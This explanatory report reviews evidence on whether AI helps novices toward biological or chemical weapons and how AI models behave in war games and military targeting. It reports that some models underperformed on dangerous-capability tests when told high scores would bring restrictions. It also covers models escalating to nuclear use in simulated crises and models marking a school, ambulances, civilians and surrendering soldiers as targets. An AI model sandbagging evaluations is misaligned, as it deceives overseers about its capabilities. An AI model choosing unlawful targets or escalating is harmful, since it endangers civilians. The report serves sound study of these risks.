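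Test scores can also understate what models can do. Bengio and colleagues report that in some experiments, models scored worse than usual on tests of dangerous capabilities when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

### Red teaming and written plans

An expert can ask a model about matters too sensitive for a public test and press it when an answer is vague. Brent and McKelvey held dialogues of this kind and obtained what they judged to be accurate guidance. But experts know what to ask and which answers to discard, so their success is weak evidence of what a beginner would get. The assessment also depends on a few people's judgement, and outsiders can seldom check it because publishing the full exchange would spread the advice.

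One objection to red teaming is that instructions that look correct may fail in the laboratory. In late 2024, AISI first saw models write experimental protocols that it judged accurate, and it reports that these have since proved feasible in a laboratory. It also found models up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting. These results suggest that the models' advice is more than plausible text, but they do not show that a novice could follow it.

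Planning trials test whether AI helps people plan an attack better than the internet alone. In *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024), OpenAI describes a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), of the US research institute RAND, had small teams draft attack plans and found no significant difference between plans made with and without AI. The models in the RAND trial had safeguards and sometimes refused to help, whereas OpenAI supplied a research version of GPT-4 that refused less often.

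Later models gave more help. Zhang and colleagues report that models notably improved novices' plans for acquiring a weapon in Anthropic's trials, and note that some earlier studies of this kind had only eight to ten participants. A larger trial, described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), had 33 participants with doctorate-level biology training. Those with a model earned 64% of the available marks on average, against 37% for those with only the internet, but the reviewers judged none of the plans fully viable.

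Partial marks are hard to interpret because one essential mistake can ruin a plan that earns 64%, but they can still show whether newer models help more than older ones, long before anyone produces a complete plan. The 33 people in the larger trial also had scientific training, so they would be better able than a novice to act on a good plan.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, compared how well novices did laboratory work with and without LLMs. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block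 dangerous answers.

From June to August 2025, participants had up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could not ask another person for help. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

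Five tasks modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using low-risk materials and a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Three of them (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus) formed the core series of steps. The researchers registered completion of all three as their main outcome before work began, so they could not switch to a more striking measure afterwards.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, or 5.2%. So did five of the 76 without it, or 6.6%. The research non-profit that ran the trial gives the rates for each task in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

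| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest difference was in growing cells, which 53 people managed with AI and 42 without. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success fell just short of statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) but reached it among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (P = 0.025). The second comparison deserves less weight because leaving out people who dropped out can make the randomly assigned groups less comparable. In the four tasks after the warm-up, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, including steps in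 tasks that few people finished.

The completions probably came from a small number of able people. If success at one core task had been unrelated to success at the others, multiplying the success rates would give only one or two completions in each group, but there were four and five. The trial's rules explain part of this gap, since participants had to grow cells before they could attempt the virus. The result also fits the chain of steps described earlier, in which a few competent people account for most of the successes.

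### What nine completions can show

Hong and colleagues had planned for many more completions. They assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 and 31 people respectively. With counts as low as five and four, one or two people can reverse the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8%, and AI would have seemed to help slightly.

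The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to about two and a half times what it was without AI.

The trial could have missed a real benefit. Suppose AI doubled a novice's true chance of completion from 4% to 8%. The expected number of completions would be about three in the internet group and six in the AI group. By luck alone, the internet group would have five or more about one time in five, and the AI group would have four or fewer about one time in four. Both would happen together about one time in twenty, so a doubling fits the result poorly, but the trial does not rule it out.

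Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group.

After the main result was known, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 people could do a task with the internet alone, about 28 could do it with AI, though the figure could be as low as 15 or as high as 52. They estimate an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the core sequence, they estimate that AI makes success 1.32 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

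These estimates use more information than the nine completions alone, because many people succeeded at the easier tasks. But the researchers chose the statistical model late, and it assumes that results on one task help predict results on another. The evidence favours a modest benefit from mid-2025 models, so it would be too strong to say that AI gave no uplift, but it counts against a very large benefit for the average novice.

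### Other laboratory results

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had a result in the same direction, but with far fewer people. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with AI had succeeded, but the paper's figures for the other group are inconsistent. Experts also gave hints to people who got stuck, so the trial is a poor model of someone working alone.

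Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that statistical significance is the wrong aim for such studies, because people differ too much and large samples are impractical. They prefer to record in detail how AI helps or misleads people. For example, they observed that an earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. But observing ten people cannot establish how large an effect is, which anyone assessing the risk from millions of users needs to know.

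AISI's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This is compatible with the Massachusetts result, in which similar numbers of novices succeeded with and without a model.

The models in the large trial were already old when the results came out in February 2026, and no repeat with 2026 models appears to have been published.

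### Why high test scores did not carry over

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the trial's results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median prediction was that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. The virologists among the respondents expected 30% and 40%. The forecasts overestimated both how well beginners would do in general and how much AI would help them.

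Part of the explanation is that specialists write the benchmark questions, using technical language and including the details that matter. A beginner may leave out a crucial detail, fail to notice a wrong answer and not know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues also found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did not do significantly better at growing cells.

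A single error can also ruin laboratory work, whereas a benchmark averages errors into a score. Suppose a task requires ten correct decisions and a model has a 90% chance of giving the right advice on each. Someone who follows it blindly gets all ten right only 35% of the time, while someone who can catch half of the errors succeeds 60% of the time. The same model, with the same test score, would be much more useful to the second person.

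Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, supports him. It re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks for the DNA task, which began with choosing materials, a step people could do entirely on a computer. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had asked for wrong items along with the right ones, and 27 of the 60 went on to use a wrong combination. Another four chose the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did.

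On the original count, 12 successes out of 56 meant that about 21% of people with the right materials could do the practical work. The new count raised that to 41%. Bad advice therefore explains more of the failure, and lack of manual skill less, than it first seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues, of SecureBio and RAND, add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift.

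The 41% in this reanalysis may overstate how much better advice would help the other 31 people, because the 29 who chose correctly may also have been the most skilled at lab work. Even among those 29, most failed. Only practical trials can show whether a model that no longer makes the old errors makes new ones at later steps.

The trial also offers mixed evidence on whether tacit knowledge is a barrier to misuse. Researchers had expected beginners to struggle with growing cells, which depends on sterile technique and practised visual judgement, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that people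 learn some manual skills better by watching than by reading. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge, but they tested participants only on computers and call the effect in a physical laboratory an open question.

The trial may have understated or overstated what AI would add in a real attempt. Participants had only eight weeks and a few hours of training in how to use the models, and could not study at home. A determined person could take longer, learn to use AI well and switch to newer models. METR adds that others may spend months building tools that make a model more useful. But participants also had a working laboratory and the right materials. They did not have to combine the tasks into a whole project or hide what they were doing, and some tasks were simpler than the real work.

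The largest gap in the evidence concerns people who are not novices. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, users with basic university training in biology may gain more than beginners because they ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Hong and colleagues found no such pattern, but nearly all their participants were near the bottom of the experience scale. METR calls for trials with teams of experts and warns that these trials will be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success in new research is hard to define, and the work could be dangerous.

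### Tools that design molecules and genomes

Chatbots mainly explain and advise. Specialised design tools, which are narrow AI, propose new molecules, proteins or genetic sequences, or predict what such molecules or sequences would do. These tools are more useful to a skilled team looking for something new than to a beginner who cannot complete known laboratory work. Evidence about the two kinds of system is therefore relevant to different attackers.

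The best-known demonstration is in chemistry. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with a company's drug-discovery software, which normally avoids toxic molecules. The researchers had it search for toxic molecules instead, and in less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 that met their criteria. These included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic.

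The team worked only on computers and made none of the molecules. Predictions of toxicity can be wrong, particularly for molecules unlike those in the software's training data, and many molecules that software can generate are unstable or very hard to produce. Attackers could also obtain toxic chemicals long before AI, as Aum Shinrikyo did. The demonstration still showed that a legitimate company could take a tool for making drugs safer and use it to design toxic molecules in an afternoon.

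Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete virus genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that infected and killed bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Such viruses do not infect people and may prove useful as medicines. The result shows that AI can produce a complete, working genome, but not that it can design a virus that spreads among humans, a much more complex problem that also involves the immune system and how people infect one another. Building and testing the designs also required a skilled laboratory, so the experiment is not evidence of what a novice could do.

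Other researchers have surveyed published biological AI tools to see which could be misused. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), which summarizes the biology findings of Bengio and colleagues, reports that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. About 14% of the highest-performing tools were therefore both high-risk and free for anyone to copy. In a survey of 375 tools, only 3%, or about 11, had any safeguards.

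"High potential for misuse" is a judgement, untested in the laboratory, about what a tool might contribute. A lack of safeguards also matters little for a tool that could do little harm. The figure matters most for the open, high-risk group, because nobody can add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. Restricting these tools would also hinder the scientists who use them to develop drugs and vaccines, and who far outnumber any likely attackers.

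Specialised tools have so far required expertise to use, which has limited who can misuse them. General-purpose AI could change that by running the tools for users. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents can carry out the first interactions with such tools, and they warn that this could lower the expertise users need. Running a tool is still far from producing a good design with it, and they recommend testing next whether agents can do so. Even with a good design, the user would still have to do the lab work that most of the novices in Massachusetts could not complete.

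## Experiments on AI in war games and target selection

Most military experiments put a language model in the place of a leader or an analyst and record what it chooses, whereas the laboratory trials measured what AI adds to a person's ability. In some of the military experiments, models play the heads of rival nuclear powers, and in others they mark targets in battlefield images. A smaller group tests how readily people accept a machine's advice about who or what is an enemy.

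### Simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) reports an early test of five language models that are now long out of date. The models ran fictional countries in three scenarios, one of which began without conflict, and chose actions ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike. The researchers converted these actions into an escalation score. Most models escalated even in the peaceful scenario, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation in any of the three.

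The scoring rule affects how much weight that last result deserves. A nuclear strike added 60 points and other violent escalation added 28, while a peaceful step subtracted only 2, so one nuclear strike outweighed 29 peaceful steps. These point values make sense as a measure of danger, but they let a score rise steeply and fall only slowly.

Salon's *Does AI want to nuke us?* (2024) quotes one model's reason for a nuclear attack: "We have it! Let's use it". That model, GPT-4-Base, was the only base model of the five tested, meaning it had not been trained to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. The other four, which the article wrongly calls base models, had this training and still escalated. Their behavior is more relevant to the products an army might buy.

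Kenneth Payne of King's College London built a longer game for *AI Arms and Influence*, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash acted as the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

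At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In 76% of the games, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic strike, meaning a large nuclear attack on the opponent's homeland. The table shows how often each model reached a given level of escalation or higher.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
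|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading unless the reader knows the game's accident rule. On each turn, there was a small chance that the software would replace a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86% of games. They caused both cases in which GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, since it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a more limited nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, which is one case in 42 when both sides of every game are counted.

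No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action they took, a return to the starting position, made up 6.9% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else in the study. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games (17%) and in all eight games with a deadline. The difference is large, though it rests on only 14 games. A safety test that used only open-ended scenarios would have made the model look restrained. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details.

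#### Comparison with human players

Payne calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but a comparison with people playing the same game would be fairer. Leaders in the past faced real consequences, and people, too, may take risks in a game that they would never take in office. Payne's study included no human players.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had teams of national-security experts, 214 people in all, play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the teams' decisions. The models and the experts agreed considerably on the overall course to take but differed on individual actions. *AI Arms and Influence* describes the models in this study as significantly more aggressive than the people. Lamparth and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the models' responses "can be more aggressive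 and significantly affected by changes in the scenario" (quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, 2026).

The models also simulated different kinds of people poorly. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the simulated decisions. An army that used such a model to rehearse a crisis could misjudge how much the outcome depends on who is in charge.

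#### Prompts and rules

The instructions in a war game can produce much of the behaviour the game measures. Payne gave each model a profile of the leader it played, and he based one of the two profiles on a risk-tolerant leader. In some scenarios he told a model that its opportunity might not come again, and in one game Claude cited that sentence as a reason to threaten a strategic nuclear strike. Every game also ended with a winner, so even a settlement that both countries survived counted as a defeat for one of them.

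Instructions can also reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found a substantial reduction after adding two simple, non-technical measures to the design of an earlier war game. The study concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The result does not fully support that conclusion, because an intervention that works in one game may fail in a crisis its designers did not foresee. But the experiment does undermine any claim that a model has a fixed tendency to escalate.

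Even details that should be irrelevant can affect a model's choices. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research showing that language models are sensitive to prompt formatting and unreliable when choosing among listed options, as Payne's game required them to do. The language of the game may matter too. Payne ran all his simulations in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* cites evidence that models make different value judgements when addressed in Arabic.

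#### Civilian targets in simulated wars

A model can avoid nuclear war and still choose unlawful targets. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 direct forces in 90 simulated conflicts, and counted how often they targeted civilian objects and objects with both civilian and military uses. All three models attacked civilian objects, at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90, so a commander's choice of model may affect how many civilians are endangered. Tolerance for civilian casualties rose in later turns, which a single-question test would not have shown.

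These models chose from written descriptions that already made clear what each target was. In a real operation, someone first has to recognise a target from an image or intelligence.

### Target identification

On 17 November 2026, Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, published tests of whether general-purpose models would identify military targets in images. Its researchers, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, tested 14 commercial chat models from eight companies, all of which can interpret images. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* notes that the study did not cover versions that companies might supply to armed forces. The researchers did not ask the models to decide on strikes, because the models usually refused such requests.

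#### Drone images

According to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, the researchers built a virtual battlefield for the first test, set in eastern Ukraine with almost 200 camera views. They made the images look realistic, added real drone footage and asked each model to draw boxes around military targets. The table combines Albeu's figures with those in NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*.

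| Model | Developer | Responses that marked at least one target |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 78% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 36% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 6% |

These percentages measure willingness. A box around a tank counts the same as a box around an ambulance, so a model that marked only lawful targets could score as high as one that marked everybody. The images Vals released are better evidence of error. Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances and medical staff in some of them, and marked 14 civilians in a single scene. Several models marked surrendering soldiers, whom the law of armed conflict protects.

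In a second test, a model only had to report whether it could see people in an image. If it answered yes, it received an image of the same place after an air strike, and then another scene. The first answer is ordinary image description, which the model has little reason to withhold, but the second image makes the purpose hard to miss. Most models continued, according to CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026), while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra stopped after several steps. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* describes a run in which Opus 5.5 helped identify four adults and two small children before refusing to continue.

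#### The school in Minab

The third test used real satellite photographs of Minab in southern Iran, where a primary school stands beside a military compound. The photographs were taken in 2024 and 2025, before a strike hit the school in February 2026, and showed the wall between the two sites. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that models marked targets with either points or boxes, and sometimes could name only three. The researchers counted the school as marked when a point fell within its outline or a box covered the building.

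Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare* reports that Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 standard trials (69%). GPT-6.1 Sol and OpenAI's two other models marked it in none. No other company's model marked it at more than about half Opus 5.5's rate.

With 32 trials, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from about 51% to 82%, so the true rate in this test could be anywhere from about one in two to four in five, but is very unlikely to be low. The interval applies only to repeats of the same test. All the trials concerned one school next to one compound, so the results cannot be used to estimate an error rate for schools in general.

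The counting rule doesn't show whether the model mistook the school for a military building or drew its box around the compound so loosely that the box also covered the school. Either mistake could kill children if someone acted on it, but a developer would have to correct the two in different ways.

The zero rate for OpenAI's models is also harder to interpret than it looks. If each model had 32 trials, a true rate of up to about 11% would be compatible with never marking the school. These models also mostly refused or returned an empty list, so they made few attempts that could go wrong. The refusals did not hold under other conditions, where the same three models marked the school in 28% to 41% of trials.

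#### Changes between models

Newer models were not always more cautious. On the satellite images, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of responses, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the share for xAI's Grok models fell from 44% to 13%.

Vals's researchers connect the rise to the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which sets out how Claude should behave. They say it omits the earlier version's emphasis on peacefulness. The timing fits, but the two models also differ in their training data and in how well they read images. To isolate the constitution's effect, Anthropic would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the old text and one with the new.

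Anthropic called the outcomes "not acceptable" and said the examples clearly broke its rules. It added that the tests assessed Claude's image recognition rather than its competence in a real military operation. OpenAI said it prohibits such uses of its public models, and both companies said they were developing more safeguards. No automatic filter blocked any request during the tests, although both companies run such filters against requests about biological weapons.

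#### More likely uses

Vals sees a more immediate risk in people using general-purpose models to label large amounts of combat video than in using them for live targeting. The models respond too slowly to steer a drone in flight, and drones carry limited computing power. But the labeled video could be used to train faster, narrower targeting systems. If the labels treated ambulances as military vehicles, tests of the finished weapon would reveal the error only if they included ambulances.

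Target selection can also start from data about people. Anthropic tested how well models link social media accounts that belong to the same person, using invented people and posts. Its Claude Mythos Preview did best. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, performed about as well as the leading models on easy and medium cases, but fell behind when the data was noisier and the invented people hid their identities better. The result suggests that withdrawing closed models would not prevent a government from using AI to trace its opponents' accounts, though invented posts may be easier or harder to link than real ones.

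### People who take a machine's advice

The Vals tests left out the officer or analyst who would normally decide whether to accept a model's answer.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. Participants gave a first answer, received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers measured how often people switched and compared this with what each person knew about AI.

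People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to relying on it too much (automation bias), and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overestimate their ability. A plausible explanation is that beginners learn what a system can do before they learn how it fails.

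Short training courses might therefore give officers just enough knowledge to trust a system too much. The experiment cannot confirm this, because Horowitz and Kahn did not assign knowledge at random, and people who know a lot about AI may also differ from others in education, occupation or confidence. The expertise they studied was also knowledge of AI rather than experience in identifying aircraft. A veteran radar operator may know little about machine learning but notice at once that an identification makes no sense.

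Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in their own judgement, and whether the adviser was described as highly competent or tested. Armed forces will normally describe the systems they issue as tested, so this last effect would be hard to avoid.

In a second experiment, *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed people images of simulated targets and asked them to tell enemies from civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answers in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

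Neither study tested serving officers in a command post. Officers have relevant practice and answer for their mistakes, which could make them more sceptical than the public, but they also work under time pressure with equipment their superiors have approved, which could make them less sceptical. The 214 experts in the war game by Lamparth and colleagues were closer to real decision-makers, but that study compared their choices with those of models.

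An officer with less automation bias can still make more errors. Suppose a system identifies 1,000 aircraft and gets 900 right. An officer who accepts every answer makes 100 errors. A more sceptical officer who catches half of the system's mistakes but overrules one in ten of its correct answers makes 50 + 90 = 140 errors. To improve on the system, an officer has to tell its bad recommendations from its good ones, and neither experiment offers a reliable way to teach that skill.

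### From a simulation to a real command

One run is enough to show that a behaviour is possible. The Minab test, for example, showed that a leading model can mark a school as a target. Repeated runs can also show how often a behaviour occurs under stated conditions, and how the rate changes when researchers alter one condition, such as the wording of an order.

The error rate in a real command also depends on how well its site lists and officers catch the model's mistakes. Suppose that a model marks a protected building as a target in 69% of cases, as Opus 5.5 did in Minab. If the command has an up-to-date list of protected sites that catches 99% of these errors, about 0.7% of such buildings remain as targets. If the list is out of date and officers accept 90% of what the model proposes, about 62% remain. The same model would therefore leave about 90 times as many protected buildings as targets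 in the second command.

Estimating the real rate would require tests with a command's own software, data, staff and deadlines. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) calls for this kind of assessment to determine whether a system is fit for purpose under the conditions in which armed forces use it. The US Department of Defense has used machine vision in targeting since 2021 and added language models more recently. Opinio Juris considers that testing has lagged behind their adoption.

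## What is known from military AI in use

Armed forces rarely disclose which of their strikes involved AI. Most public knowledge comes from official statements, insiders who usually speak anonymously, and outsiders' inferences from casualty counts. An official statement is good evidence that a system exists but weak evidence that it works well. Insiders can describe how people used a system, but outsiders can seldom check their accounts. Casualty counts can show that more civilians died after an army adopted a system, but not that the system caused the increase.

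### The targeting cycle

A strike follows a series of steps, and software can help with all of them. Armies name and divide the steps differently, but the work is broadly the same.

| Step | What people do | What AI can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Gather images, intercepted messages and phone locations | Flags unusual changes and translates messages |
| Identification | Decide what a building is or who a person is | Recognises objects and faces, and rates how likely a person is to be a fighter |
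| Nomination | Propose a target and give it a priority | Ranks targets and suggests a weapon and a unit |
| Legal review | Judge whether an attack would be lawful | Estimates damage and compares the target with lists of protected sites |
| Strike | Launch the weapon and, where possible, call it off | Guides the weapon or, in an autonomous weapon, selects the target |
| Assessment | Establish what the weapon hit and whom it killed | Compares images from before and after |

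Airwars, a non-profit that records civilian harm in war, follows an invented man called Christo through a similar cycle in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*. Christo's phone enters an area that an army is watching, and software translates one of the phone's messages as containing "launching soon". No translator is on duty to check. Another program uses his calls, online contacts and movements to give him a risk score of seven out of ten, and the army treats anyone with seven or more as an enemy. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the score. Airwars says that advanced militaries already use this technology, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

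The analyst seems to have several separate signs that Christo is a fighter. If three independent checks each mistook 20% of civilians for fighters, all three would be wrong about only 0.8% of civilians. But if the checks all depend on the same phone data, all three could be wrong about almost 20%. The analyst can't tell these cases apart from a screen that only lists the three results side by side.

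Legal review may not catch such an error. A military lawyer can ask whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken precautions, but usually relies on the file that analysts prepared. If the file describes a school as a barracks, the lawyer may correctly apply the law to the wrong facts. In September 2026, witnesses at a congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

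### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's Gospel system mainly proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender rates people. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said in an interview that year that its automated system had produced 100 new targets a day during the fighting of May 2021. He said the military had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza. In early November 2023, the military announced that its targeting division had identified more than 12,000 targets in the new war.

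Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from testimony. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian publication *+972 Magazine* published a report by the journalist Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. According to them, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said that staff checked several hundred of the identifications and found about 90% correct. The army then approved wide use of the list. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

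The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful.

The two sides agree that software combined intelligence about suspected militants and that a person approved each target, but they disagree about what the approval involved. A written rule requiring an independent check does not disprove testimony that officers skipped it, and the accounts of six anonymous officers cannot establish how a whole army behaved. Records of how long officers spent on each file would help settle the disagreement, but Israel has not published them.

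If 10% of the 37,000 were wrong, Lavender had marked 3,700 people by mistake. A random sample of 300 with 30 errors would put the true rate between about 7% and 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people. How the army defined an error is a larger uncertainty. Under a broad definition, someone with loose ties to Hamas might count as a correct identification even if the law of armed conflict protected him as a civilian.

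The error rate also leaves out people killed alongside a correctly identified target. The officers told *+972 Magazine* that early in the war the army allowed the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If so, commanders set that limit, and strikes within it could have killed more civilians than Lavender's mistakes did. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 deaths by the end of 2025, without separating fighters from civilians. Nobody outside the Israeli military can tell how many of those deaths came from strikes that began with either system.

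### Project Maven in Somalia

Google, an early partner in Project Maven, left in 2018 after protests about its role in AI targeting. Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines images, radar signals and other intelligence on one screen. According to the journalist Katrina Manson, US forces in Iraq, Syria and Somalia were using Maven to detect objects in drone video by December 2017. That is about four years before the date Opinio Juris gives for machine vision in US targeting.

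One early strike appears to have followed directly from a Maven detection. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, draws on Manson's book to describe the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat later told NPR, the US public broadcaster, that he had been on his way home from work at an olive press with two friends. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but if Barakat's account is true, the fatal mistake was the human judgement that its passengers were a threat.

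Shabibi looked for a wider effect by using Airwars data to compare alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived. Airwars gathers local reports of civilian deaths, grades their credibility and gives a range for the number killed. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, and the table adds deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
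|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

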